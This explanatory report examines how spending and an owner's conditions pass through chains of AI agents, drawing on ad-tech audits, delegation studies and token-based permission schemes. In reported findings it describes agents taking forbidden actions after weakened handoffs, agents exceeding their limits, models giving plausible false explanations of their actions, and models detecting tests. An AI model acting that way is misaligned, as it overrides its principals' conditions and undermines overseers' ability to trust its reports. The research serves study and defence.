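A large AI bill can still be traceable, as spending by OpenAI's own researchers shows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In mid-August, an earlier OpenAI report (2026) had put the median at just over $600. These are list prices, and OpenAI runs the models itself, so its actual costs are different. To rank its researchers by use, the company has to know how much each of them used, so it can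 at least trace the spending to a person. The researchers also seem to think the money is well spent. When they were asked what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

Chris Talevi, Domino Data Lab's security chief, told IT Brew that when he joined in 2026 the company had no limits on AI use, and some employees were running up exorbitant bills while others didn't know where to start. He and the finance chief set an annual budget and divided it into a monthly allowance of tokens for each team and employee. The company could already see who the heavy users were, but it hadn't limited their use. A budget for each person or agent can do that without tracing purchases further down the chain.

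The largest body of evidence is a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries, which Oxford Economics conducted in February and March 2026 for Splunk, Cisco's monitoring software company. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports that 55% said they couldn't effectively control AI costs. Yet 91% of a leading group, and 69% of everyone else, said they could accurately attribute those costs to particular agents, models and workloads. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them said they could trace their AI costs but couldn't effectively control them.

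The 91% needs some discounting, because Splunk sells tools for this job and chose its leading group partly for closely monitoring AI, including its cost. Companies chosen that way are likely to say they can attribute costs. The 69% is more informative, because 31% of the other respondents don't claim to be able to trace costs even among their own systems, where no supplier can refuse to answer. The question also doesn't cover where money goes after it leaves the company. The owner of the market report could truthfully answer yes after matching $10 to the model provider and $40 to the research agent, without knowing that the broker existed.

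Attributing a cost to an agent doesn't settle who should deal with it, either. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports from the same survey that 38% of respondents' organisations hadn't decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent. The article describes an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute, which would look like a performance failure to engineers and an attack to the security team.

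Tracing costs money, so a company might reasonably decide that a five-cent purchase isn't worth tracing. In the survey, 57% said that telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation, cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that monitor other agents than on the original application.

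Small unexplained purchases can be a sign of a more serious problem. Barnett, the director of cyber security at Toro Solutions, says that an agent making hundreds of needless requests may be wasting money, but that its owner also has to ask why it is making them and what it has access to. Mattson draws a parallel with stolen cloud accounts, which criminals used to mine cryptocurrency. Victims often discovered the theft through the bill. A hijacked agent and one stuck in a loop can cause the same sudden rise in spending. The company can stop either one by cutting off the money, but to find out which it had, it needs a record of what the agent did and on whose instructions.

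## What has online advertising shown about money passed through automated intermediaries?

Advertisers were sending money through chains of automated intermediaries long before AI agents could buy anything, and auditors have traced some of it from the first payer to the last recipient. The first full audit took about two years, even though every company in the audited chains had a name and a contract with the companies next to it, and many had agreed to open their records.

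### From advertiser to publisher

*Programmatic advertising* is the automated buying of ad space, usually one showing of an ad (an *impression*) at a time. The advertiser (the owner, in this chain) gives a budget to an agency. The agency sets up a campaign on a buying platform, or demand-side platform (DSP), which bids for space on the advertiser's behalf. A publisher, such as a newspaper, offers its space through a selling platform, or supply-side platform (SSP). When a reader opens a page, an exchange runs an auction among the buying platforms, and the winner's ad appears. Selling platforms often run the exchange themselves, so auditors tend to count the two as one step.

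Each company takes a fee as the money passes through. Some ad space also goes through resellers, which buy it from one seller and offer it elsewhere, adding another intermediary and a markup.

### The missing 15 pence

The accounting firm PwC carried out the first audit for ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers. ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) covers 15 advertisers, eight agencies, five buying platforms, six selling platforms and 12 publishers. The advertisers all bought under "disclosed" arrangements, in which they are supposed to see what the intermediaries charge. On average, PwC divided each pound they spent as follows:

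| Recipient | Share of £1 |
|---|---|
| Agency | 7p |
| Buying platform | 8p |
| Other technology on the buying side (ad serving, checks, data) | 10p |
| Unattributed | 15p |
| Selling platform | 8p |
| Other technology on the selling side | 1p |
| Publisher | 51p |

PwC compared the buying-side and selling-side records of the same ad sales. After buying-side fees, 75p of the average pound was left to pay for the ad, but the selling platforms recorded receiving only 60p. ISBA calls the 15p difference the "unknown delta".

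Nobody showed that the missing money had been stolen. Some possible explanations involve an intermediary keeping money without disclosing it, such as through a fee missing from the data or a resale between technology companies. Others, such as currency conversion and estimates used to fill holes in the data, would leave a gap in the records even if every company had behaved properly. The gap ranged from nothing in some chains to 86% in one.

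PwC calculated the publishers' average share of 51% by giving each supply chain equal weight, however little money went through it. Eleven of the 12 publishers each received more than 51%, which suggests that small, expensive chains pulled the average down.

A bigger limitation is that PwC could trace so few impressions. The advertisers showed 267 million impressions on the participating publishers' sites in early 2020, and PwC could match only 31 million of them (12%) between the buying and selling sides. Only 19% of the advertisers' impressions went to those publishers, so PwC followed roughly 2% of everything these advertisers bought. The 15% gap applies only to the matched impressions, so the table does not show that an advertiser could trace 85% of its money.

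ISBA and PwC published a second study in January 2023. According to Digiday, the unattributed share had fallen to 3%, the match rate had risen from 12% to 58%, and the work took nine months, compared with more than 18 for the first study. McCarthy (2023) reported that the publishers' share had risen by eight percentage points, in *Publishers praise programmatic progress, but now urge scrutiny of the long tail*.

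This was real progress in record-keeping, but it doesn't show that intermediaries gave up 12% of advertisers' spending. Some of the gap may have been measurement error that better data removed, and some may have been fees that PwC couldn't see in 2020 but could see in the second study. Like the first study, the second looked at premium publishers and not at the thousands of small sites where much of the advertising runs. Critics quoted by Mi3, an Australian trade publication, objected that 96% of impressions still couldn't be matched from end to end. That is compatible with a 58% match rate if the critics counted every impression the advertisers bought. The comparable figure for 2020 would then be the 2% above, and end-to-end matching would have only about doubled, to 4%.

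### Permission, formats and names

Getting the data caused most of the delay in the first audit. PwC sometimes had to ask four companies to approve access to a single data set covering one part of one chain. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, said in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the problems with data access and quality were the real story.

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, also had trouble getting data. For ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), 67 companies wanted to take part, 44 completed the legal work and 21 got the data. Investigators from the consultancy Kroll found that each company in the trade generally has a contract only with the next one in the chain. The advertiser has a contract with its agency, the agency with the buying platform, the buying platform with the selling platform,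 and the selling platform with the publisher. An advertiser therefore often has no right to know the terms further down. Likewise, the owner of the market report has no right to the broker's records.

The ANA recommends that advertisers either contract directly with the buying platform or require their agency to obtain and pass on access to the platforms' logs. Its own results support this advice. Only 12 of the 19 companies the researchers approached handed over logs of individual impressions, but where they did, records from different companies matched more than 99% of the time.

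But getting permission takes bargaining power. Jounce Media, an advertising research firm, told the ANA that an advertiser spending under $50 million a year probably can't negotiate terms with a selling platform. An owner spending $50 on a market report could not negotiate such terms alone.

Common data formats also helped. In 2020 PwC received dates as 13-digit numbers from one company and as "11.01.20" from another. Some companies recorded revenue to 19 decimal places and others rounded it to the penny, even though a web ad usually costs less than a penny. ISBA and its partners later produced a standard toolkit for financial audits, which auditors credited with speeding up the second study.

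Advertisers can also check the names of sellers in three kinds of public or shared record:

- *Ads.txt* is a file on a publisher's website that lists the companies allowed to sell its space. As MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab issues final ads.txt specs* explains, the industry's standards body designed it to keep counterfeit space off the market. Google's buying platform can check the file automatically and restrict a campaign to authorised sellers.
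- *Sellers.json* works from the other side. An exchange or selling platform lists the publishers and intermediaries it sells for. Bozinny, in *Why Sellers.json Is Limited*, warns that the lists need regular maintenance to stay accurate.
- The *SupplyChain object* is a short list attached to each offer of ad space. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* describes one entry, or "node", for every company in the direct flow of payment, plus a field that marks whether the list is complete.

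In an example from Equativ, an advertising technology company, a reseller copies the original seller's node and adds its own below it. The buyer receives both names before deciding whether to bid. Equativ advises sellers to follow these standards because many buyers enforce them, and sellers that don't comply can lose revenue.

The object has no field for what each company keeps. A buyer can learn that a reseller stands between it and the publisher, but not whether the reseller takes 5% or 50%. The nodes in Equativ's example aren't signed either, so the buyer relies on the sellers' honesty and on cross-checks against the public lists. (Signed records of agent chains are meant to remove that dependence.)

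A 2026 revision of the SupplyChain object adds companies that handle an offer without taking part in the payment. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* reports that many recorded chains will become longer as transparency improves. This increase doesn't mean that any new intermediary has joined. If AI agents start to keep better records, their chains may appear to lengthen for the same reason.

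### Traceable money can still be wasted

Unlike ISBA, the ANA measured how much advertising money bought ads that a real person had a chance to see, on sites that weren't built mainly to carry ads. In the $123 million of spending it examined, only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform bought such ads. Another 29 cents went to intermediaries' fees, and the remaining 35 cents went to ads that didn't meet these criteria or couldn't be measured.

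These 36 cents aren't comparable with the 51p in the British study, which counted all the money that reached a publisher. Much of the ANA's 35 cents also reached a publisher. Made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the spending, and the researchers could identify those sites because they had the records.

The ANA now repeats the exercise every quarter. The latest results, reported in Digiday's *CTV ad costs rose nearly 20% in Q3 after adjusting for quality*, cover $175.5 million spent by 102 marketers in the third quarter of 2026. The share of spending that bought a good impression was 43.1%, down from a record 45.1% in the second quarter. Made-for-advertising sites received 0.4%. Connected television, which has no such sites, accounted for 41.6% of the spending, but that can explain only part of such a large fall in their share. Advertisers learned which sites wasted their money and largely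 stopped paying them.

Fees, however, took 28.5% in the latest quarter, close to the 29% of 2023, after dipping to 23.7% at the end of 2025. The two samples contain different advertisers, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that several years of better records have lastingly reduced what intermediaries charge. An advertiser can drop a bad website by changing its settings, but replacing a platform is much harder, and the new platform will also charge fees.

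Another 19.1% of spending went on impressions that nobody could measure, so advertisers don't know whether those ads were any good. Access to the underlying logs is also still patchy. Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown* reported that only 21 of the 39 companies taking part in a voluntary transparency programme in the second quarter of 2025 had full access.

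Buyers can also trace a payment, run every standard check on what it bought and still get something worthless. TAG (2026), an advertising industry group that certifies companies against fraud, studied "AI slop", mass-produced pages with little or no human input. Slop pages had less detected fraud than ordinary sites, and more of their ads were viewable. Advertisers paid about 15% more for an impression of acceptable quality on slop pages. Similarly, the owner of the market report could identify every supplier and still have bought bad figures.

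### How far the comparison holds

Money is probably easier to trace in advertising than in chains of AI agents. PwC's 290 supply chains were combinations of a few dozen companies that repeatedly handled the same advertisers' business, so one data-access clause could cover millions of impressions. An agent paying through x402 can buy from a company it has just found and never deal with it again. If the purchase is a $15 dataset, a lawyer's letter about it would cost far more than the dataset.

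That objection is weaker where many agents buy through the same marketplace or payment service. Large buyers made the SupplyChain object a condition of doing business, so individual advertisers didn't have to negotiate it with each reseller. An agent marketplace could likewise refuse sellers that won't name their suppliers, though it might lose some brokers.

Agents' work is harder to standardise than ad buying. An ad-buying platform does much the same job for every impression, and the buyer's and seller's logs record the same event, so an auditor can compare them. A research agent, however, might buy one dataset for $25 and use it in reports for ten customers. Even with perfect logs, someone would have to choose a rule for dividing the cost among them.

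The two kinds of chain also form in opposite directions. Ad space starts with the publisher and passes through intermediaries on its way to the buyer, so the offer can list their names. The research agent, however, may accept $40 and discover only halfway through the job that it needs a broker. It could ask the owner before hiring one or disclose the broker afterwards, but it couldn't have named the broker in its original offer.

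One advantage for AI agents is that their standards are still new, whereas advertising companies built incompatible systems for years and then had to reconcile them. An A2A task already has an identifier, and if agents passed a common one down the chain from the beginning, much of the matching PwC had to do would be unnecessary. The companies would still have to agree to show their records to someone other than their immediate customer, which was the harder part in advertising.

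### Agents that buy advertising

Advertising agencies have begun to use AI agents to buy media, so some of these chains now have an agent at the top. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes a test that the agency Rise has been running with a supermarket client since June 2026. Rise uses an audit log from PubMatic, a selling platform, that records the time and details of each change an agent makes. Staff use the log to see when the agent goes outside its limits, and they can also ask why it made a change. The record of the change is better evidence than the agent's explanation, since a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with what it did.

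PubMatic also makes its money from the sale of ad space, so a buyer who relies on its log is relying on the selling side's records. In 2023 it was among the platforms that declined to join the ANA's study or couldn't supply data in time. For an independent check, an agency would need its own log of what the agent did to compare with PubMatic's.

The log doesn't yet show what a particular course of action cost in model use. Rise estimates the cost of its tests from licence fees, token spending, staff time and the share of the campaign budget that paid for ads, a method one of its executives called "a very rough math equation". Dept, another agency, is building tools to produce readable logs of agents' decisions, and its technology head says a human is accountable for every piece of work. In a survey of video advertisers for IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), 40% wanted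 humans involved when agents buy ads, and 36% wanted an audit trail.

Agencies are also working out who pays for the agents. One executive told Digiday that their agency was trying both billing clients for tokens separately, as materials, and combining token and staff costs in a single price. A single price would hide the agent's cost from the advertiser, and the ANA's benchmark, which leaves out agency fees, wouldn't reveal it.

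## Does the owner's instruction survive each handoff?

The owner's condition that the data be legal to republish has to reach the broker's agent. But that agent receives only what the research agent wrote, and the research agent received only what the assistant wrote.

### How a condition gets lost

An agent that delegates a task can pass it on unchanged or alter it first. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of safety risks when one agent instructs another, lists some common alterations: splitting the task up, leaving out sensitive context and rephrasing the aim. The receiving agent gets only the altered text, not the original task or the reasons for the changes. Some omissions are deliberate, since a sub-agent looking up sales figures for a report doesn't need the whole plan for that report. Problems arise when the delegating agent misjudges what the next one needs.

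An agent can also receive a condition intact and be unable to apply it. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, points out that a sub-agent can't check a rule about a customer's risk profile if nobody has told it the profile. Similarly, if the right to republish the figures depends on the country of publication, a broker's agent that doesn't know the country can't choose a suitable licence. Under SARC, the deepest layer that still has the necessary information does the check. In the market report example, that might be the assistant, which sees the data only after the broker has paid $15 for it.

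Even when a handoff keeps a condition, it can make the condition sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a summary can't go to a vendor until the security team approves it. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

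The researchers ran 1,296 such cases on six model configurations. In every case, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. A separate model call then wrote the handoff, and another chose an action based on it, without access to the full policy. When the handoff included the finding unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action. When it left the missing approval for someone later in the chain to resolve, the finding was weakened in 76.7% of cases and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Condensing the finding over several steps weakened it in 97.2% of cases and led to a forbidden action in 31.9%.

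The 97.2% figure doesn't measure the effect of depth. The model wrote all the simulated steps in a single response, and the milder and harsher condensing differed in wording and format as well as in the number of steps. The acting agent also had instructions to trust the handoff and not to stop just because of a caveat, which probably raised the number of forbidden actions.

### The zone of indifference

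Those instructions gave the acting agent a wide *zone of indifference*. Tomašev and colleagues take this term from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current AI agents comply with any request that doesn't break a firm rule from their safety training or system instructions. As chains get longer, a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents because each one acts as an "unthinking router".

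In the market report, the research agent might ask the broker's agent for last year's sales figures at no more than $25. Nothing about that request is suspicious. Every agent could follow its own rules and the owner would still get figures it can't publish.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, or to ask a person. They don't test this, but Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea. In 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, they told the acting agent to check for visible authorisation before going ahead, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still as bad as before, so any other agent that relied on them would face the same risk. And if the condition has disappeared from the request entirely, the broker's agent has no reason to ask about it.

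### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson put the problem into a formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), which tried to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Suppose each level of a hierarchy serves the aims of the level above with fidelity *a*, a number between 0 and 1. With *n* levels there are *n* − 1 handoffs, so the work at the bottom serves the aims at the top with fidelity *a*ⁿ⁻¹. The chain behind the market report has five levels, from the owner to the dataset service, so if *a* is 0.9, the overall fidelity is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

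*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents. If each handoff loses 3% of what the owner intended, five handoffs lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. The 3% is an illustration and doesn't come from any measurement.

Williamson's 66% was a share of effort. The republishing condition either arrives or doesn't, so here the 66% has to mean its chance of arriving. An owner with ten such conditions would expect to lose three or four, and if the losses were independent, all ten would arrive about 1.5% of the time.

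The formula assumes that fidelity is the same at every level and that later agents never recover what was lost. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for errors in a chain of AI agents under attack. If later agents can partly make up for earlier errors, the formula gives only the highest possible failure rate.

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz objected to treating fidelity as a constant. They modelled workers whose effort depends on their pay and on the chance that a supervisor will check them. Adding levels need not limit the size of the firm unless workers can tell when a check is coming. Fidelity therefore depends partly on how the firm supervises people. AI agents don't work for wages, but the distinction may still matter for them, since Tomašev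 and colleagues cite evidence that language models can sometimes detect when somebody is testing them.

### What happens over several handoffs

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, varied the number of handoffs. Each test started with a work brief containing twelve facts, such as the owner of a job, a deadline or a forbidden step. Six agents in turn received only the previous agent's message and had to write out the whole brief again. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts after six handoffs, whatever format it wrote in. A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82%.

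The small model's results make it possible to test Williamson's formula, taking the fidelity of the first handoff as *a*:

| Format of the message | Facts left after one handoff | After six, by the formula | After six, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an order to keep every fact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| JSON, a data format, with fixed fields | 80% | 26% | 75% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 82% | 30% | 61% |
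| Lines of label and value | 77% | 20% | 62% |

The formula works well for prose but poorly for the other formats. The small model lost about a fifth of the facts when it converted a brief into a rigid format, but far fewer when it copied a brief already in that format. With JSON, it lost less than five percentage points in total over the next five handoffs.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway down the small model's chains, it was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

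Zeng told the agents to reproduce everything, but real delegation usually involves reworking the text. Zeng cites a much worse result from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), where accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to stages that transform the content instead of copying it.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of changing agents from that of shortening the message. The tasks were 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chain gained less from experience than the single agent did, by 19% to 48%.

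Liu then gave each new agent the complete record of earlier rounds instead of a note. In the games where three of the models had lost the most, the chain did about as well as the single agent or slightly better, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss.

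These notes recorded agents' findings rather than an owner's instructions, but a brief written from another brief has the same weakness. In the market report, every brief after the assistant's is written from another brief.

### Checks, retries and the original instruction

Liu's figures also show how losses can stop compounding. With OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, a rule that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, almost exactly Williamson's 0.9. A missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time, because the next agent could discover it by playing. If *a* is the chance that a rule survives a handoff and *r* is the chance that the next agent restores a missing one, the share of rules in the notes settles at *r* / (1 − *a* + *r*). The formula gives 0.14 / 0.25, or 56%, and the measured share levelled off at about 50%.

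The broker's agent can't rediscover the owner's condition in this way, because nothing in a dataset reveals that somebody three handoffs away wants to republish it. For a condition like this, *r* is close to zero unless the agent can ask the owner or read the original instruction.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how much access to the original problem helps later stages recover from an early error. Four small open models solved mathematical word problems in four stages, with each stage normally seeing only the previous stage's output. The researchers planted a wrong value in the first stage. Showing the original problem to all three later stages raised accuracy by 23 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. On the main model, showing it only to the next stage improved retained accuracy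 just as much and added about 60 tokens per problem. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers blanked out the words of the problem, so the longer prompt alone didn't explain it.

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer chain. An agent had to work through 1,284 tasks from a simulated student's semester. Whenever an agent's context window filled, it handed the remaining work to a new sub-agent. In one version, each agent passed on a reference to the complete history, which the next could search. At depth 70, an agent faced an exam question about a lecture from 497 tasks earlier. It searched the history, found the lecture and answered correctly. Even with a fidelity of 0.97 per handoff, Williamson's formula would have left only 12% after 69 handoffs.

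In the comparison version, each agent had to copy its instructions into its message to the next agent. After dozens of handoffs, the warning that the exam tested the lectures had disappeared, and the agent answered incorrectly from general knowledge. The version with the searchable history passed 70% of tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks back, compared with 32% for the version with copied instructions.

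All of those agents ran inside one program. A research company might not want to show its broker a customer's full instruction, because it could reveal the customer's plans and budget. The company could still pass on, word for word, the conditions that suppliers must obey.

Checking also helps if the checker can see what is missing. Suppose each handoff loses a condition 10% of the time, and a checker catches 80% of those losses and gets the brief corrected. Each handoff then preserves the condition 98% of the time instead of 90%, and four handoffs preserve it 92% of the time instead of 66%. But a checker that reads only the shortened brief can't notice an omission. Ao and colleagues show that a planner can correct its mistakes in using reports by going over them again, but has to return to the source for a fact the reports left out. Retries have the same limitation. If the broker's agent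 starts again from the same incomplete request, it may well buy the same unusable dataset.

Sun and colleagues restored four things to their damaged handoffs: an explicit order to stop, the unmet requirement, the person who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When only the order to stop was left out, 7.0% of agents chose a forbidden action. Leaving out any one of the other items did not change the agents' actions. Telling the next agent that it must not proceed seems to matter more than explaining why.

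Developers have begun to give similar advice. GitHub recommends that a handoff state what the user asked, what the agents already know, which part the sub-agent is responsible for and what it should return. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds success criteria and instructions on when to stop and report uncertainty. It also describes a "fork", which, unlike an ordinary sub-agent, inherits the whole conversation and so doesn't depend on a brief for its background.

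### Depth, team size and difficulty

Much of the research on teams of agents doesn't examine the depth of delegation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, for example, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for a team under a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, rather than failure rates.

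The success rates differed much less. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks on average, separate agents in 37.0% and teams with a lead agent in 46.3%. The separate agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and the teams with a lead agent only slightly more often. A lead agent with one layer of sub-agents has a depth of only 2, so the study can't show what a third or fourth layer would do. As teams grew, results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, improved up to seven agents and then got worse.

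The type of task affected performance far more than the team's structure. On financial analysis, a lead agent with sub-agents scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because the agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Across all tasks and teams, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. The researchers gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, though in practice teams often get a bigger one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

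Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to Zeng, they attributed more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents. The rest involved poor specifications or poor checking, which can ruin a single agent's work just as easily.

Long jobs are also harder even when nobody delegates. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on series of software operations that depend on each other. The pass rate was 92.9% for single tasks and 74.4% for series of 20. Since people tend to use deep chains for long and difficult jobs, anyone who simply compares deep and shallow chains would mistake some failures caused by the job's length or difficulty for effects of depth.

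Instructions can also fade within a single conversation. In the worst case reported in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it always obeyed instructions to *do* something. A handoff might help, because a new sub-agent starts with an empty conversation and, if the brief includes it, a fresh statement of the prohibition. Rewording the owner's condition as an instruction to do something might also help, though the study didn't test that. For example, "Don't buy data we can't republish" could become "return the republishing licence with the data", which asks for something the next agent can see.

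Delegation can also improve results when agents learn to do it well. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), agents trained to delegate recursively did better on long documents than a single agent allowed several attempts. They also beat a fixed chain of agents, each of which read one part of the document and passed a summary to the next. The chain scored 0.203, only slightly above the 0.187 scored by a single agent with one attempt.

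Other comparisons favour less delegation. In Bu and colleagues' mathematical tests without a planted error, one direct call to the model beat the four-stage pipeline on three of the four models. A three-stage version roughly matched the direct call. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegation in AI search. When a question required knowledge the delegating model lacked, delegation could make the answers substantially worse, while the same model did much better using the search tool itself. An agent that knows little about a subject may be unable to brief another agent on it well.

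### Errors that spread between agents

Errors can also spread among agents that exchange messages in both directions, even if the chain is shallow. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this process. In the early stages, an error grows if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where *β* is the rate at which agents pick it up from each other and *δ* is the rate at which they drop it. *ρ*(*A*), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who receives messages from whom, measures how well connected the group is. It is zero in a one-way chain of any length, so an error can travel down the chain but can't circulate and grow. In a group of ten agents that all receive each other's messages, it is nine.

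The broker's agent in the market report sees the research agent's request but not how that agent works, so it can inherit only the errors in the request. Sub-agents that share files or a conversation history can see much more. The complete history that kept the lectures available at depth 70 would also expose later agents to every mistake made by earlier ones. Passing down the owner's exact conditions instead of the full history would avoid most of that exposure.

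## Can authority and budgets be passed down without growing?

An agent that receives the owner's exact conditions can still ignore them. Software outside the agent can enforce some of these conditions by blocking any action the agent isn't permitted to take. *Attenuation* is the rule that each handoff may narrow the permissions passed down but never widen them.

### Attenuation in the market report

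Suppose for now that every agent in the market report pays from the owner's account. The owner gives the assistant $100, and the permissions narrow on the way down:

| Agent | Limit | May buy | May hire other agents | Condition on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $100 | model use, research, data | yes | legal to republish |
| Research agent | $40 | data | yes | legal to republish; sales figures only |
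| Broker's agent | $25 | data | no | legal to republish; last year's sales figures only |

*Bounded Agents* gives a precise rule for working out each row. An agent gets only the permissions that the agent above it has and that its own role also allows. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are those two sets of permitted actions, the agent gets *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. It must also obey every prohibition on either list, so if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two sets of prohibited combinations of actions, it gets *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂. Delegation therefore can't add permissions or remove prohibitions. The research agent can't give the broker's agent $45 or permission to buy software, because it has neither itself.

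The software around the agents does this calculation, so nobody can get a larger allowance by persuading a model. When delegation crosses between companies, though, the dataset service needs a way to check what the broker's agent is allowed to do.

### How OAuth records a chain

OAuth is the standard behind the prompts to let an app read your calendar. If you agree, an authorisation server gives the app a token, a digital pass with a limited set of permissions. Agents can use an extension called *token exchange*, in which an agent sends the server its own credential and the token it received, and gets a new token for the next step.

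Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of identity standards for agents, explain that the new token can name the owner and the agent separately. The "sub" (subject) field still names the owner, while the "act" (actor) field names the agent using the token. Earlier agents appear in further "act" entries, nested inside the first. When the broker's agent approaches the dataset service, the token would contain:

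```
sub: owner
act: broker's agent
     act: research agent
          act: assistant
```

Many systems flatten this chain to a single identity. The dataset service can identify only the owner if an agent reuses the owner's token, or only the account if several agents share an API key. Either way, the service can't apply a rule such as "the broker's agent may buy but not hire", and the owner can't cut off one agent without cutting off the others. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

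Even the full list of actors doesn't limit authority by itself. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft standard from May, that the earlier actors "remain informational only". The dataset service may see that the research agent was involved, but under the standard this doesn't affect whether it should accept the request. There are also no common rules for keeping the list intact from one exchange to the next. An agent that exchanges its token twice can appear twice, so counting the entries can overstate the chain's depth.

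The June version of Prasad and colleagues' draft proposes six sets of rules for such lists, including some that disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure could matter to a broker, which has as much reason to hide its customers from its suppliers as to hide its suppliers from its customers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that different kinds of token have no consistent way to describe an agent acting for somebody else. These are Internet-Drafts, proposals that expire after six months unless somebody renews them.

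OAuth also makes narrowing slow, because an agent that wants to give a sub-agent fewer permissions has to ask the authorisation server for a new token. Each company normally runs its own server, which accepts another company's tokens only if the two have arranged it beforehand. The research agent may have only just found the broker, so their companies may have no such arrangement.

### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

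Some tokens, such as the macaroons that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder add a restriction without asking anyone. The holder adds the restriction to the end of the token and calculates a new seal from the restriction and the old seal. The calculation can't be run backwards, so the next holder can't recover the old seal and remove the restriction. Tomašev and colleagues proposed macaroons for delegation between agents.

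To check a macaroon's seal, a seller needs the secret that created the token. Anyone with that secret can also forge tokens, which is a problem when the parties don't trust each other. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can produce.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds a protocol for agents on top of Biscuit. The Agent Identity Protocol's token is a series of signed blocks. The owner's system signs the first, which sets the permissions, budget, expiry and maximum depth, and each agent that delegates adds another. Prakash gives this example:

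| Block | Signed by | Passes authority to | Tools | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the owner's system | orchestrator | any, plus delegation | $5.00 |
| 1 | orchestrator | research analyst | search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | research analyst | temporary sub-agent | search | $0.10 |

A seller checks every signature and restriction in the token before accepting a request. If the research analyst had written $0.60 in Block 2, the check would fail. Each block must also state why the agent is delegating, though any text satisfies this requirement.

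The example is flawed because the research analyst delegates in Block 2 even though Block 1 doesn't pass on the permission to delegate. Strict attenuation should make that impossible. The protocol's written rules rely on the depth limit to control delegation, so the separate permission has no clear purpose. But an owner who wanted the broker's agent to buy data without hiring anyone would need that permission to be enforced.

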